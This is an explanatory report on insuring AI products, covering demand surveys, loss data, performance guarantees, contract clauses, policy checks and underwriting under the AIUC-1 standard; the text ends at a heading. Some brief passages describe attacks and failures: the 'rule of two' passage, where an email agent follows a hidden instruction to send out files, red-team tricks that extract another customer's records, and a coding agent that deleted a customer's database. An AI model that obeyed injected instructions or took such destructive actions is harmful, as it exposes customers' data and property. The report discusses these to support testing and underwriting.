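The most widely cited evidence of demand is a survey reported in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025) by the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance companies. The association surveyed 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions at businesses that use generative AI, in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% were interested in cover for generative AI, and about two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it.

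Survey respondents can express interest without committing to buy, so these answers don't show how many businesses would buy a policy with known exclusions at a known price. The sample also leaves out businesses that don't use generative AI. The association's press release adds that 71% of "surveyed businesses" had adopted the technology, but Insurance Portal traces that figure to a different survey. The headline results also don't show how many businesses require insurance from their AI vendors. Armilla says that large companies now require it as a standard condition, citing three unnamed clients of its own.

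In the survey, the businesses keenest to buy the insurance were heavy users of generative AI and those that had already had a serious incident (Carrier Management, 2025). Insurers call this adverse selection. If mostly high-risk businesses buy, a price based on the average business is too low, and when the insurer raises it, the safer ones drop out. A contract requirement may reduce this problem, because when a customer demands cover from all its AI vendors, the careful ones have to buy it too.

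### Evidence of losses

To price a liability policy, an insurer wants to know how often AI systems cause losses and how much each loss costs. Public counts of lawsuits don't show either. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, with 137% growth in the latest year. Atrium attributes the same growth figure to Testudo's data, so the count probably comes from Testudo, which sells AI insurance. Anyone can check that the lawsuits exist, though, because they are public records.

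The count shows what people sue over. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright claims 11.2%, but an insurer can't use either figure to estimate how often a chatbot gives costly advice. A lawsuit may end without a payment, and the data omit refunds that vendors give customers who don't sue. To turn the number of lawsuits into a rate, an insurer would also need to know how many systems were in use.

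Incident databases include harm that never reached a court, but they depend on press coverage. The AI Incident Database logged 346 cases in 2025, according to TechRound, and deepfakes accounted for about half. These cases are useful for studying fraud but offer very little evidence about the error rate of a product that works roughly as its vendor intended.

Insurance claims would be better evidence, but few are public. Coalition studied nearly 200 cyber claims from 2023 to 2025 and found that chatbots were involved in 5% of the web privacy claims, or at most ten claims. Those claims were about recording conversations without consent, so they provide no evidence about wrong answers.

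More years of claims data will help insurers less with AI than with house fires. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. Claims from two years ago therefore concern much weaker systems, which people trusted with smaller jobs. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers test the systems directly and use the scores to fill in for some of the missing claims history. Performance insurance already works largely this way.

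### How a performance guarantee works

A vendor often promises in its contract that its product will reach a certain accuracy. If the product falls short, the vendor's ordinary errors policy may not pay, because, as Armilla notes, such policies commonly exclude liability that the vendor took on only by contract. Performance insurance, such as aiSure and the version that the insurer Mosaic began selling with Munich Re in 2026, covers that promise.

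1. Metric. The vendor promises something that later events can confirm. Examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* include property valuations within 10% of the final sale price and a factory system that finds 95% of defects.
2. Test data. The insurer compares the model's past predictions with what happened. Munich Re (2023) also reviews how the vendor trains and updates the model, and how far its performance varies under stress, over time and between subsets of the data.
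3. Threshold. From these results the insurer estimates how likely each level of performance is, as Emerj describes. If the tests suggest a miss rate of around 1.6%, a vendor that guarantees 1.6% might break its promise every other year. A guarantee of 2% is easier to keep and cheaper to insure. The policy states the agreed figure.
4. Monitoring. During the policy period, someone keeps comparing predictions with outcomes.
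5. Payout. If the system misses the threshold, the vendor owes its customer compensation and the insurer reimburses the vendor. Barker, for example, values luxury goods that serve as security for loans. It pays the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers that promise.

Reinsurance News reports that the insurer can use the performance data to settle claims quickly. Mosaic's Dennis Bertram says the concept has produced claims since 2018, but does not say how many or for how much.

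Armilla sells a similar warranty, and One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) gives sample terms. Here the insured is the business that buys the AI. It must give the vendor time to fix the problem before claiming directly from Armilla. This is safer for a customer whose vendor might become insolvent, since the payment doesn't pass through the vendor's accounts.

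A vendor can also give a guarantee without an insurer behind it, but the customer then depends entirely on the vendor's ability to pay. Holland & Knight (2025) advises such vendors to exclude chance events outside their control from the guarantee and to consider including its cost in the product's price, because US state regulators may otherwise treat the guarantee as insurance.

### A worked example

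Suppose a bank uses an AI tool to stop fraudulent payments. The bank faces 100,000 of them a year, and each one the tool misses costs $500. The vendor guarantees that the tool will miss no more than 2%, but over the year it misses 3%.

| | Guaranteed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 2% | 3% |
| Missed frauds | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Bank's loss | $1 million | $1.5 million |

The payout is the number of cases, times the excess miss rate, times the loss per miss:

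100,000 × (3% − 2%) × $500 = $500,000

The bank still bears the $1 million it would have lost if the tool had worked as promised. If there is a 10% chance of this shortfall and the tool otherwise meets the guarantee, the insurer's expected cost is 10% of $500,000, or $50,000 a year. The premium has to be higher than that to cover the assessment, the insurer's other costs and its margin, and to allow for error in the 10% estimate. If the true chance were 20%, the expected cost would be $100,000.

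Armilla's sample warranty would pay less. Its limit is the annual cost of the model, so if the bank paid $200,000 a year, it could recover at most $200,000 of the $500,000. The premium is 3% to 5% of the subscription, here $6,000 to $10,000, plus an assessment fee of $10,000 to $20,000, charged only once when several customers use the same model. If the chance of a full payout were 10%, the expected payout would be $20,000, at least twice the premium. The price makes sense only if the insurer expects to pay in full less than once in twenty years. These terms date from June 2024 and may have changed.

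### Frequent errors and rare harm

Munich Re says that this insurance suits errors that are frequent and cost little each. The fraud example shows why. If the tool's true miss rate stayed at 2% and each miss was independent of the others, the yearly total would rarely differ from 2,000 by more than about 100. A total of 3,000 can't be bad luck, so the fraudsters, the data or the model must have changed. But with only 1,000 cases a year, a rise from 20 misses to 30 would happen by chance about once in fifty years, so the insurer would sometimes pay for chance variation.

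Suppose that about once in ten years the same tool wrongly freezes a large company's accounts, at a cost of $10 million. The expected cost is $1 million a year, as much as all 2,000 misses that the guarantee allows. But a year of test data would have about a 90% chance of containing no such event, and a wrongful freeze would not change the miss rate, so the performance policy would pay nothing. The company would have to make a liability claim, and Armilla's liability policy, which has a limit of $5 million per model, would cover half of it.

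A guarantee can worsen harms it doesn't measure. One of Munich Re's examples is a promise to catch every fraudulent transaction. A vendor paying for that promise has a reason to make its tool flag more honest customers, since a tool that blocked every payment would miss no fraud. The bank would need a separate limit on false alarms.

Nobody learns how well the applicants rejected by a hiring tool would have done the job, so much of the relevant outcome is never observed. Differences in how often the tool recommends each group are easier to measure. Armilla's sample warranty includes "fairness metrics", so a vendor could guarantee, for example, that the tool recommends older and younger applicants at similar rates. If the tool didn't meet that guarantee, however, the money would go to the employer and not to the applicants.

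Munich Re also tells vendors that a guarantee can shorten the trial period before a sale, and asks "why perform lengthy POCs [proofs of concept] when the outcome is insured?" This is reasonable for the customer's own losses, because the insurer has already tested the model and will pay if it underperforms. But a trial can also show that a tool treats other people badly, and the insurer may never have measured that.

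### When the data or the model changes

Past test results are useful only while the system and its surroundings stay roughly the same. For example, a tool trained on last year's fraud gets worse as fraudsters change their methods, even if no one changes the tool. Data Science Conversations, a podcast that interviewed Munich Re, lists this drift among the main difficulties in pricing the cover, along with short performance histories. The insurer's 10% in the example is mostly an estimate of how likely such changes are, which can't be determined from old data.

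Products differ in who bears this risk. Munich Re's *aiSelf*, for companies insuring AI that they use themselves, covers drift. The sample terms of Armilla's warranty exclude use of the model with "missing, inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading data" compared with the data that Armilla tested. Data about a new kind of fraud would be accurate but different, so the exclusion might not apply, though the customer could still have to argue the point. The warranty also excludes cyberattacks, outages and any modification by the vendor that changes the model's performance. Someone has to investigate why the tool got worse to decide whether an exclusion applies, which slows the payout.

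Vendors often update AI products, so a warranty based on a single assessment could lose much of its value within months. Harbor measures an agent again whenever its model, tools or data change. This protects the customer better, provided the insurer keeps the cover in force when the new result is worse.

The hardest case is when the frontier developer changes the model that the vendor rents. The sample warranty excludes "the Vendor's modification", and it is unclear whether that includes an update the vendor didn't make and perhaps couldn't refuse. Future policies may be clearer and less generous. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by upstream model providers' failures for now, because three providers account for more than 80% of deployments and one fault could produce claims from many vendors at once. Under such an exclusion, the bank's vendor would have to pay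 the $500,000 itself if a faulty update to the rented model caused the extra misses.

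## Writing the insurance clause and verifying the cover

A customer that doesn't want to rely on silent cover has to ask for explicit AI cover in the supply contract. Dawson (2026), in *Covering AI*, a newsletter from the insurance seller Armilla, quotes such a clause from a Fortune 100 company. The provider must "obtain and maintain, at its own expense, insurance coverage for AI-related risks", in amounts "satisfactory to" the customer. The risks include claims of bias and discrimination, hallucinations, copyright infringement and regulatory penalties. The clause gives no figure, but Dawson reports that customers often require more than 10 million per claim, presumably in dollars. Armilla's liability policy pays at most $5 million per model, so a provider might need additional insurers to reach that amount.

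### Who asks for AI insurance

Dawson gives three examples from Armilla's recent work, without naming the vendors or their customers. A video generation platform with about $200 million in revenue had to show cover for copyright infringement and bias. Makers of HR software, with revenues from $300 million to more than $3.5 billion, had to show discrimination cover for their hiring tools. Several other AI vendors needed cover for hallucinations, bias and infringement. In June 2026 Armilla AI described three more sales that were waiting for proof of insurance, including a start-up's voice agent for a call centre. In all three, the customer had already approved the technology and insurance was the last requirement, so it was not used to choose the safer product.

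The contracts that Armilla has seen also give customers direct control over the product. Vendors must test their compliance every year and promise to follow the EU AI Act and two risk management standards. They may not deploy or update an AI system without the customer's written approval, and the customer gets thirty days to review new technology or a new outside AI provider. For two years after the contract ends, the customer may inspect training data, model architecture, decision logs and tests. These terms could make a product safer even if insurers asked vendors nothing. But a vendor that licenses its model from a frontier developer usually can't disclose the developer's training data, and a vendor with fifty customers might need fifty approvals before it could fix a fault.

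Other sources describe demand for more ordinary insurance. EPIC's *Beyond the Sandbox* (2026), advice from an insurance broker, reports that most large buyers are starting to require technology errors insurance and cyber insurance from AI vendors, often in one policy. Relm Insurance's *Tech E&O for AI Products* calls the same two policies non-negotiable in most purchasing reviews. It doesn't mention demands for a separate AI policy, although Relm sells AI liability cover and would have good reason to mention them if it often saw them. Honigman advises customers to make AI insurance a condition of the contract, but also reports that many vendors don't have it yet. Armilla also quotes Gartner (2026), but Gartner advises companies' lawyers to consider AI insurance for their own company. Some large customers probably do demand AI insurance from vendors, but Armilla bases its claim that this is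 now a standard condition on its own clients.

### What public contracts require

Government terms are easier to check because anyone can read them. The California Department of General Services' *Information Technology General Provisions* (2025), the state's standard terms for cloud services, require general liability and workers' compensation insurance, plus any other insurance specified in the contract. The department's *Generative AI ITGP*, a section on AI, makes the contractor liable for any hallucination that harms its work for the state, but doesn't require insurance to cover that liability. The general terms also cap most liability at the purchase price, with exceptions for breaches of law, intellectual property claims, injuries and the costs of a data breach, but not for hallucinations.

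California adds terms when it rates an AI purchase as moderate or high risk. The California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) require the contractor to measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of its training data and output, and let the state audit both. They don't mention insurance either.

The General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, published a revised draft clause on language models in June 2026 and took comments until 3 August (GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026)). PubKGroup's list of the draft's key requirements includes government ownership of data, a ban on training models with that data and notice of incidents within 72 hours, but not insurance.

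Some public buyers require errors and omissions insurance, the ordinary policy most likely to cover an AI error. VITA's *IT special insurance coverages*, guidance from Virginia's technology agency, recommends it for every IT supplier except sellers of simple off-the-shelf software. Alliant's *Insurance Requirements in Contracts* (2026), a broker's manual for public bodies, calls for technology suppliers to carry at least $2 million of errors and omissions cover and $2 million of cyber cover. The manual discusses the new AI exclusions, but its template names no AI cover, and Alliant expects to decide "case-by-case" until a pattern emerges.

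### A fuller clause for the hiring tool

The Fortune 100 wording doesn't settle how much cover the vendor must buy, how long it must last or how the customer can check it. For the hiring tool in the earlier examples, a fuller clause might read:

1. The vendor will carry liability insurance that expressly covers errors and discriminatory results of the tool, whether the fault lies in the vendor's software or in a model it rents.
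2. The insurance will pay up to $10 million per claim and $20 million a year, with defence costs on top.
3. The insurance will cover every version of the tool that the customer has used, including claims that arrive within five years after the contract ends.
4. The vendor will tell the customer within ten days about any cancellation, any new AI exclusion and any claim that could use up a quarter of the yearly limit.
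5. Each insurer will have a rating of at least A-:VII from the agency A.M. Best.
6. The vendor will supply the policies and all endorsements before the customer first uses the tool and after each renewal.
7. If cover lapses, the customer may stop using and paying for the tool. The liability cap will not apply to losses that the missing insurance would have paid.

The figures are invented, and a vendor will resist some of these terms or find them hard to buy.

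### Naming the losses

The clause lists losses instead of requiring "AI insurance" because that label covers very different products, some of which pay only for deepfakes. Fenwick says AI cover is splitting across cyber, errors and omissions, directors and officers, and employment policies, so no single policy is comprehensive. A customer should start from the harm this particular product could do and let the vendor find the policies that cover it.

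The list of required cover can also be too broad. The Fortune 100 clause includes regulatory penalties, which Relm says errors policies often limit or exclude. A vendor that can't buy such cover breaches the contract as soon as it signs. A sample clause in *Technology Professional Liability Errors and Omissions Insurance*, from the contract-wording database Law Insider, requires errors cover "without any exclusions unless approved in writing". Every policy has exclusions, so the customer would have to approve a long list of them or ignore its own clause. A duty to disclose AI exclusions is easier to enforce.

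Policies usually exclude liability that exists only because of a contract, and this also affects the vendor's indemnity. According to Alliant, the insurer still pays if the vendor's own mistake would have made it liable without the contract, but may refuse to cover the vendor's promise to defend the customer. Armilla advises vendors to ask their broker in writing whether the policy expressly covers AI claims, whether this exclusion leaves the indemnity uninsured, and who decides whether AI caused a loss.

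In a discrimination case, the indemnity itself may be unenforceable. PLUS's *Managing AI Deployment Risks* (2026), by two lawyers at Dentons, describes US courts that refused to let a company pass on its whole liability under anti-discrimination law. In 2010, a federal court in Maryland rejected such a claim by Blockbuster because shifting all responsibility would defeat the employment statute's purpose. In a disability case the same year, an appeals court reasoned that refusing the indemnity encourages companies to take care.

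Some courts let the company recover the vendor's proportionate share of the liability, or sue over a separate duty such as reporting defects. An employer could therefore have the vendor promise to test the tool across age and racial groups and report what it finds, and sue if the vendor breaks that promise. The lawyers expect courts to look more favourably on such terms than on an attempt to shift all the risk to the vendor. Insurance for the vendor's own liability to applicants is useful whether or not a court enforces the indemnity.

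### How far a $10 million limit goes

EPIC and Alliant both advise customers to base the limit on the possible loss, not the contract price. Suppose 2,000 rejected applicants sue the vendor of the hiring tool and win $5,000 each, or $10 million in total, and the vendor's defence costs another $2 million. A $10 million limit that includes defence costs leaves only $8 million for the applicants. If the insurer pays defence costs on top of the limit, the policy covers the full $12 million. Relm says many errors policies pay defence costs on top but others don't, so the customer has to check.

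The outcome also depends on whom the applicants sue. If they sue the employer, the vendor covers the employer's legal costs under the indemnity. Alliant warns that insurers usually count such costs as damages, which reduce the policy limit even if the vendor's own defence costs do not.

Now suppose the same defect affects five of the vendor's customers, each with 2,000 applicants and a separate lawsuit. The losses total $60 million, but the policy has an aggregate limit of $10 million for the year.

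| | One customer | Five customers |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | $10 million | $50 million |
| Defence costs | $2 million | $10 million |
| Left for damages if the limit includes defence costs | $8 million | Possibly nothing |
| Left for damages if defence costs are on top | $10 million | $10 million |

If the policy limit includes legal fees, defending five lawsuits could use it up. Even if the insurer paid defence costs on top of the limit, the policy would cover only a fifth of the damages, or $1,000 per applicant if everyone shared equally. They may not, because settling the first case in full would leave nothing under the policy for the other four.

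Alliant notes that errors and omissions policies usually have a yearly limit no higher than the limit per claim. The clause above requires a yearly limit of twice the per-claim limit, which helps if two unrelated claims arrive in one year. It may not help if one defect causes several claims, since many policies treat all claims from one error as a single claim. Alliant suggests a separate limit for the customer's contract or a policy dedicated to it, though it says neither is perfect. A dedicated policy can also be too expensive for the size of the contract. AgentInsured estimated that a $5 million limit would cost $15,000 to $45,000 a year. If a $10 million limit cost twice as much, a dedicated policy would take 30% to 90% of the fee on a $100,000 contract. Smaller customers will mostly have to share a limit, and should ask how many others share it and what claims are already pending.

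Vendors often reach a high limit by adding an excess policy, which pays once the first policy runs out. Brokers often describe excess policies as "following form", meaning they have the same terms as the policy underneath. Alliant calls this a myth and quotes several excess policies under which the stricter of the two policies' exclusions always applies. If the first $5 million policy covers AI and the $5 million excess policy excludes it, the vendor has only $5 million of AI cover.

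A large self-insured retention can make the whole policy useless because, unlike with an ordinary deductible, the insurer owes nothing until the vendor has paid that amount. A vendor that can't pay the first $250,000 may therefore get nothing from a $10 million policy. Alliant recommends policy wording that lets the customer pay the retention instead, because some courts have refused to allow this without such wording.

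### Matching the limit to the indemnity and the cap

When a customer claims on an indemnity, it can collect no more than the smallest of three amounts:

- the loss that the indemnity covers
- the liability cap
- what the vendor and its insurer can pay between them

Relm advises vendors to carry at least enough cover to match the liability cap in their largest contract. If that contract is worth $5 million and caps liability at twice its value, the vendor needs at least $10 million of cover. The rule protects the vendor, but it doesn't help a customer whose possible loss far exceeds the contract's value. For a $100,000 hiring tool, the same multiple would cap liability at $200,000, so a $10 million policy would do the customer little good.

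One compromise is a higher cap for named kinds of claim, which EPIC calls a "super-cap". The contract could keep the usual cap of a year's fees for most disputes and allow up to $10 million for discrimination claims and other losses that the insurance covers. The vendor can accept this more easily because its insurer would bear most of the extra liability. Honigman also advises customers to exempt third-party claims over AI output from any waiver of consequential damages, since the vendor could otherwise argue that the waiver bars recovery of losses the policy would pay for.

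The wording of the higher cap affects who bears defence costs. If the parties set the cap at $10 million and the policy has only $8 million left after lawyers' fees, the vendor owes the remaining $2 million. If they set it at "the insurance proceeds actually available", the vendor owes $8 million and the customer bears the rest. The second wording also gives the vendor an incentive to buy a poor policy.

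### Additional-insured status

Public bodies routinely ask to be additional insureds on a supplier's general liability policy, so that they can claim on it directly. But according to Alliant, insurers generally won't add customers to an errors policy, because it insures the competence of a particular professional. Most AI losses belong under errors policies, so additional insured status will seldom help the buyer of a hiring tool or a tax assistant. It is more useful to a factory whose AI system could injure a visitor, as long as the general liability policy has no AI exclusion.

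A customer that becomes an insured under the vendor's policy may be unable to collect when it sues the vendor for its own losses, because some policies exclude claims by one insured against another. The Rhode Island Division of Purchases' *General Conditions Addendum A* deals with this by requiring suppliers to have the state exempted from any such exclusion.

### Claims over old versions, and after the contract

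Errors policies normally cover a mistake only if the claim arrives during the policy year and the mistake was made after a "retroactive date" stated in the policy. Relm gives the example of a vendor that launches a model in January and buys cover in June with a June retroactive date. The policy may not cover claims over the January launch, even if they arrive in July.

Alliant's template and the City of Sierra Madre's *Insurance Requirements* call for a retroactive date before the contract or the start of work. That suits an architect who starts drawing after signing. But an AI vendor may have built its tool two years before the customer signed, and the insurer could argue that the mistake that led to the claim was made then, before the retroactive date. The date should go back to when the vendor began developing the product.

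Both also require cover for five years after the work ends. If the vendor drops its policy and no replacement covers its past work, the vendor must buy an extended reporting period, which lets it report later claims to the old insurer. Drafters who copy a template should read all of it, because its terms may conflict. One paragraph of Alliant's technology exhibit requires errors cover for three years after the services end, while another requires five years for all claims-made policies.

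### Notice, financial strength and suppliers

Customers traditionally ask the insurer for thirty days' notice before it cancels a contractor's policy. Alliant reports that insurers rarely agree to this, and that many risk managers now rely on the contractor to tell them, which it sees as a conflict of interest. It adds that cancellation in the middle of a policy year is rare. For AI cover, the greater danger is probably that the insurer adds an exclusion at renewal. A notice clause that mentions only cancellation would not require anyone to tell the customer about the exclusion.

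An A.M. Best rating has two parts, a letter for financial strength and a Roman numeral for size. Class VII means the insurer has $50 million to $100 million more in assets than it owes, so a single $10 million claim could use up 10% to 20% of that surplus before reinsurance. A customer with several million dollars at stake may want a larger insurer. If the vendor bought its policy through a coverholder such as Armilla or Testudo, the customer should check the ratings of the insurers that would pay claims.

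Alliant no longer insists on "admitted" insurers, because so much business insurance now comes from outside the admitted market. A customer whose old contract template still requires them would rule out most specialist AI policies. A customer that drops the requirement loses some protection, because state guarantee funds generally don't cover claims owed by failed insurers outside that market.

Many templates also make the supplier obtain the same insurance from its own subcontractors. Applied literally to AI, this would oblige a small vendor to demand and verify proof of cover from OpenAI or Anthropic. The federal draft clause does try to bind the whole chain. Its data duties would extend to model developers that have no contract with the government, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. A private customer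 has less bargaining power, so it can more realistically make the vendor answer for its suppliers' failures, as EPIC advises, and require that the vendor's policy cover faults in the rented model. It should then check that policy for any exclusion of losses caused by upstream providers.

### Checking the policy behind the certificate

Vendors usually prove their insurance with a certificate, a short form from their broker that lists the types of policy, the limits and the dates. A vendor whose errors policy has an absolute AI exclusion can show the same certificate as one whose policy covers AI in full. Section 384 of California's Insurance Code requires certificates to warn that they do not "amend, extend or alter the coverage". If the broker makes a mistake on the certificate, the policy still governs. Alliant says the most common mistakes involve additional insureds and notice of cancellation.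 California's IT terms therefore require separate endorsements and do not accept a mention on the certificate as enough.

A careful check would go through these documents:

1. The declarations page, for the insurer, the limits, the retention and the retroactive date.
2. The schedule of endorsements, for forms such as CG 40 47 and for any title that mentions AI, algorithms or automated decisions.
3. The full errors policy, for its exclusions of discrimination, contractual liability and upstream failures. Insurers write these policies in their own words, so form numbers won't reveal much.
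4. Every excess policy that counts towards the limit.
5. A statement from the broker of claims already paid or reserved against this year's limit.

A customer with hundreds of vendors can't read every policy in full. Alliant argues that thorough checks could have shifted some losses of tens of millions of dollars, even on small purchase orders. One contributor to its manual sells verification software, but the point is sound, because a contract's price is a poor guide to the harm it can cause. A customer could read the full policies for tools that make decisions about people, move money or control machines, and accept the schedule of endorsements for the rest.

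### When cover lapses

Alliant recommends treating any failure to maintain or prove the insurance as a material breach, which allows the customer to end the contract. For large projects, it also suggests letting the customer withhold payment and buy replacement cover. Buying that cover would be difficult with an AI vendor, because a new insurer would want to examine a product that the customer can't open for inspection, and might refuse to cover earlier mistakes.

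The customer could instead sue for what the missing policy would have paid, which might be $10 million in the example with one customer. But the vendor may have let its insurance lapse because it was short of money, in which case a judgment against it could be worth very little. The right to stop using the tool is more valuable, since it prevents further uninsured losses and gives the vendor a reason to restore cover quickly. An employer can go back to reading applications by hand, but a hospital or bank that depends on the vendor's system may need months to replace it and should plan for that before signing.

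The requirement to keep cover for five years after the contract ends is the hardest to enforce, as Alliant concedes for architects and engineers. By then the customer has no payments left to withhold and no service to cancel. So the customer can hold back part of the final fee until the vendor shows that it has paid in advance for an extended reporting period.

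## Judging whether underwriting changes what a vendor does

An insurance clause can make a vendor buy a policy, but the product gets safer only if the insurer demands something the vendor wasn't already doing. The fullest account of how an insurer could do this is the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues. It mostly recommends methods and has less on what insurers do today. AIUC, which led the report, sells insurance and certificates that rely on the same methods.

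### What an underwriter needs to know

An application usually begins with a questionnaire. Besides revenue and sector, Trout and colleagues would ask whether the system deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how open-ended its task is, and how closely people supervise it. Two products with the same model and safeguards can pose very different risks if one trades shares and the other summarises documents for a law firm. Some of the most useful questions are about staff, such as who manages AI risk, what powers that person has, and whether they can explain the system's main safeguards.

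Underwriters should know the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. An email assistant with all three could read a malicious message and follow a hidden instruction to send out the company's files. Removing any one ability stops that attack, and an underwriter can check the agent's permissions to see whether the vendor has removed one.

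Vendors often answer questionnaires incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose, and the answers soon go out of date. The report therefore wants insurers to run or require four kinds of test:

- Benchmarks are standard sets of questions. They let an insurer compare systems but reveal little about how one product will do its particular job.
- Performance evaluations measure how often the product fails in normal use, for example how often a tax assistant invents a rule.
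- In red teaming, testers try to make the product fail, for example by tricking a support agent into revealing another customer's records.
- In chaos testing, they break one part of a system on purpose, for example by corrupting one agent's output, to see whether the fault spreads.

A performance evaluation of the hiring tool could compare how often it recommends older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. A questionnaire might ask only whether the vendor tests for bias, and the vendor could truthfully answer yes even if its tests had found a large difference.

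### From test results to a premium

Trout and colleagues propose this formula for the price:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is what an incident costs. Insurers can estimate it partly from similar human mistakes, since a chatbot that copies a protected text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. Red teaming helps show how bad the worst case could be. Probability is the chance of an incident each time someone uses the product. Insurers can estimate it from performance evaluations until there are enough claims to study. Exposure is the amount of use, which the report proposes measuring by calls to the model instead of revenue. The other factors adjust the price for safeguards, sector, and accumulation risk, which is the chance that one cause produces claims on many policies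 at once.

Suppose a bank's support agent handles a million requests a year, and 2 in 100,000 lead to a claim. The average claim costs $5,000, because most are small and a few are very large. All figures here are invented.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 1 million × 2 in 100,000 | 20 a year |
| Expected loss | 20 × $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Financial sector | × 1.5 | $150,000 |
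| Accumulation risk | × 1.25 | $187,500 |
| Profit margin of 25% | ÷ 0.75 | $250,000 |
| Good safeguards | × 0.8 | $200,000 |

The least certain number is the failure rate of 2 in 100,000. An agent with that rate would get through 5,000 test conversations without a failure about nine times in ten. A clean result would therefore rule out only rates above roughly 60 in 100,000, and at that rate the expected loss would be $3 million. An underwriter can do better by counting ordinary errors, which are more common. If one answer in 500 is wrong, 5,000 tests should turn up about ten wrong answers. If one wrong answer in a hundred leads to a claim, the rate is again 2 in 100,000, but the tests don't measure how often wrong answers lead to claims.

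The discount for safeguards can also count them twice. If the vendor's filters were on during the tests, the measured error rate already reflects them. A separate discount makes more sense for a safeguard such as a quick way to shut the agent down, which reduces the size of a loss but not the number of errors. The formula also leaves out the insurer's running costs, though by the report's own account thorough AI underwriting takes a lot of manual work.

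### The controls in AIUC-1

An insurer can save some of that work by relying on a standard that someone else has checked. AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, dates from 2025 and has more than fifty controls in six areas. CompliancePoint, which sells compliance services, lists them, and the table gives a few examples.

| Area | Examples of controls |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Limit the agent to data that its task and user require, and keep customers' data apart |
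| Security | Test the agent with hostile input, and stop it from exceeding its authority |
| Safety | Test before release, and have third parties test for harmful output, including bias, every three months |
| Reliability | Prevent false answers, and have third parties test these and the agent's use of tools every three months |
| Accountability | Keep logs, name the people responsible for handling failures, and check the suppliers of models |
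| Society | "Implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse |

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, gives a hypothetical example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. Under control D003, the vendor shows that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that its transactions have limits, and that the system records each tool use. Under D004, testers try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data, or make decisions outside its job. The test report lists the pass criteria, faults, repairs and retest results.

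The same method could have helped with the coding agent that deleted a customer's database, because a tester would have asked the agent to delete a database and checked whether anything stopped it. But AIUC treats human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control, so a customer that wants a person to confirm every deletion should write that into the contract.

Vendors may instead show a certificate for another standard. Trout and colleagues compare how four standards deal with hallucinations. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention them. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends safeguards but is voluntary and offers no certificate. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, has a general control for invalid output. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against their sources,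 and a product must reach set scores to pass. Trout and colleagues liken this to measuring a car's braking distance instead of asking whether it has brakes. The comparison favors AIUC's own standard, but they disclose the conflict of interest, and a reader can check most of the comparison against the published standards.

The tests are more demanding in some areas than in others. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a vendor can satisfy some of the safety and society controls with documents alone. An employer buying a hiring tool should also ask what the bias test measured. Testing whether the tool makes offensive remarks about older people would not show whether it ranks older applicants lower.

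### Who tests and who has passed

The vendor and an auditor first decide which controls apply to the product. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC's own team then helps the vendor fix any gaps and runs the technical tests. Schellman reviews the evidence and decides whether the product meets the standard. CompliancePoint estimates that a company with AI governance already in place may finish in five to ten weeks. The certificate lasts a year, as long as the technical tests continue at least every three months. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter.

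Sensiba, an auditor with provisional accreditation, says auditors must examine the product's code, configuration and logs as its customers use it. The standards company BSI also offers certification (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). In October 2026 the AICPA, the US accountants' association, announced a joint certification with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the accountants' existing review of a supplier's general controls (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The scheme is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

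More auditors will give vendors more choice, which could make the audits weaker. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that auditors compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" reviews have already damaged trust in SOC reports. AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, whereas the bodies that certify companies to ISO 42001 are accredited by outside organizations.

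Several well-known companies have passed:

- ElevenLabs, for its voice agents, after more than 5,000 simulated attacks (Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*)
- UiPath, for its office automation agents, after more than 2,000 technical evaluations (TechIntelPro (2026))
- KPMG, for its aIQ Capture platform, after more than 900 tests (KPMG (2026))
- Fieldguide (2026), for agents that help accountants with audits
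- Intercom, which sells customer service agents

The number of tests is a poor measure of how strict they were, because a simple product may need fewer and thousands of easy tests may find nothing. A customer would learn more from how many tests the product failed and what the vendor fixed afterwards.

Customers can look up certificates in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. UiPath's entry, for example, shows a certificate for version 1.0 of AIUC-1 (Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026)). Because the standard changes every quarter, a customer should ask which version the vendor passed and what the latest tests found. Zeltser also advises asking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor has considerable freedom to choose what the auditor sees.

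The certificate can affect whether a vendor gets insurance. ElevenLabs says that passing allowed "leading insurers" to cover its agents. In StackAware's podcast episode *Insuring AI in an agentic future*, AIUC's standard lead, Emil Bender Lassen, discussed how the standard also influences insurance rates. But AIUC doesn't publish its prices, so outsiders can't check how much a better score saves a vendor.

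### AIUC's conflict of interest

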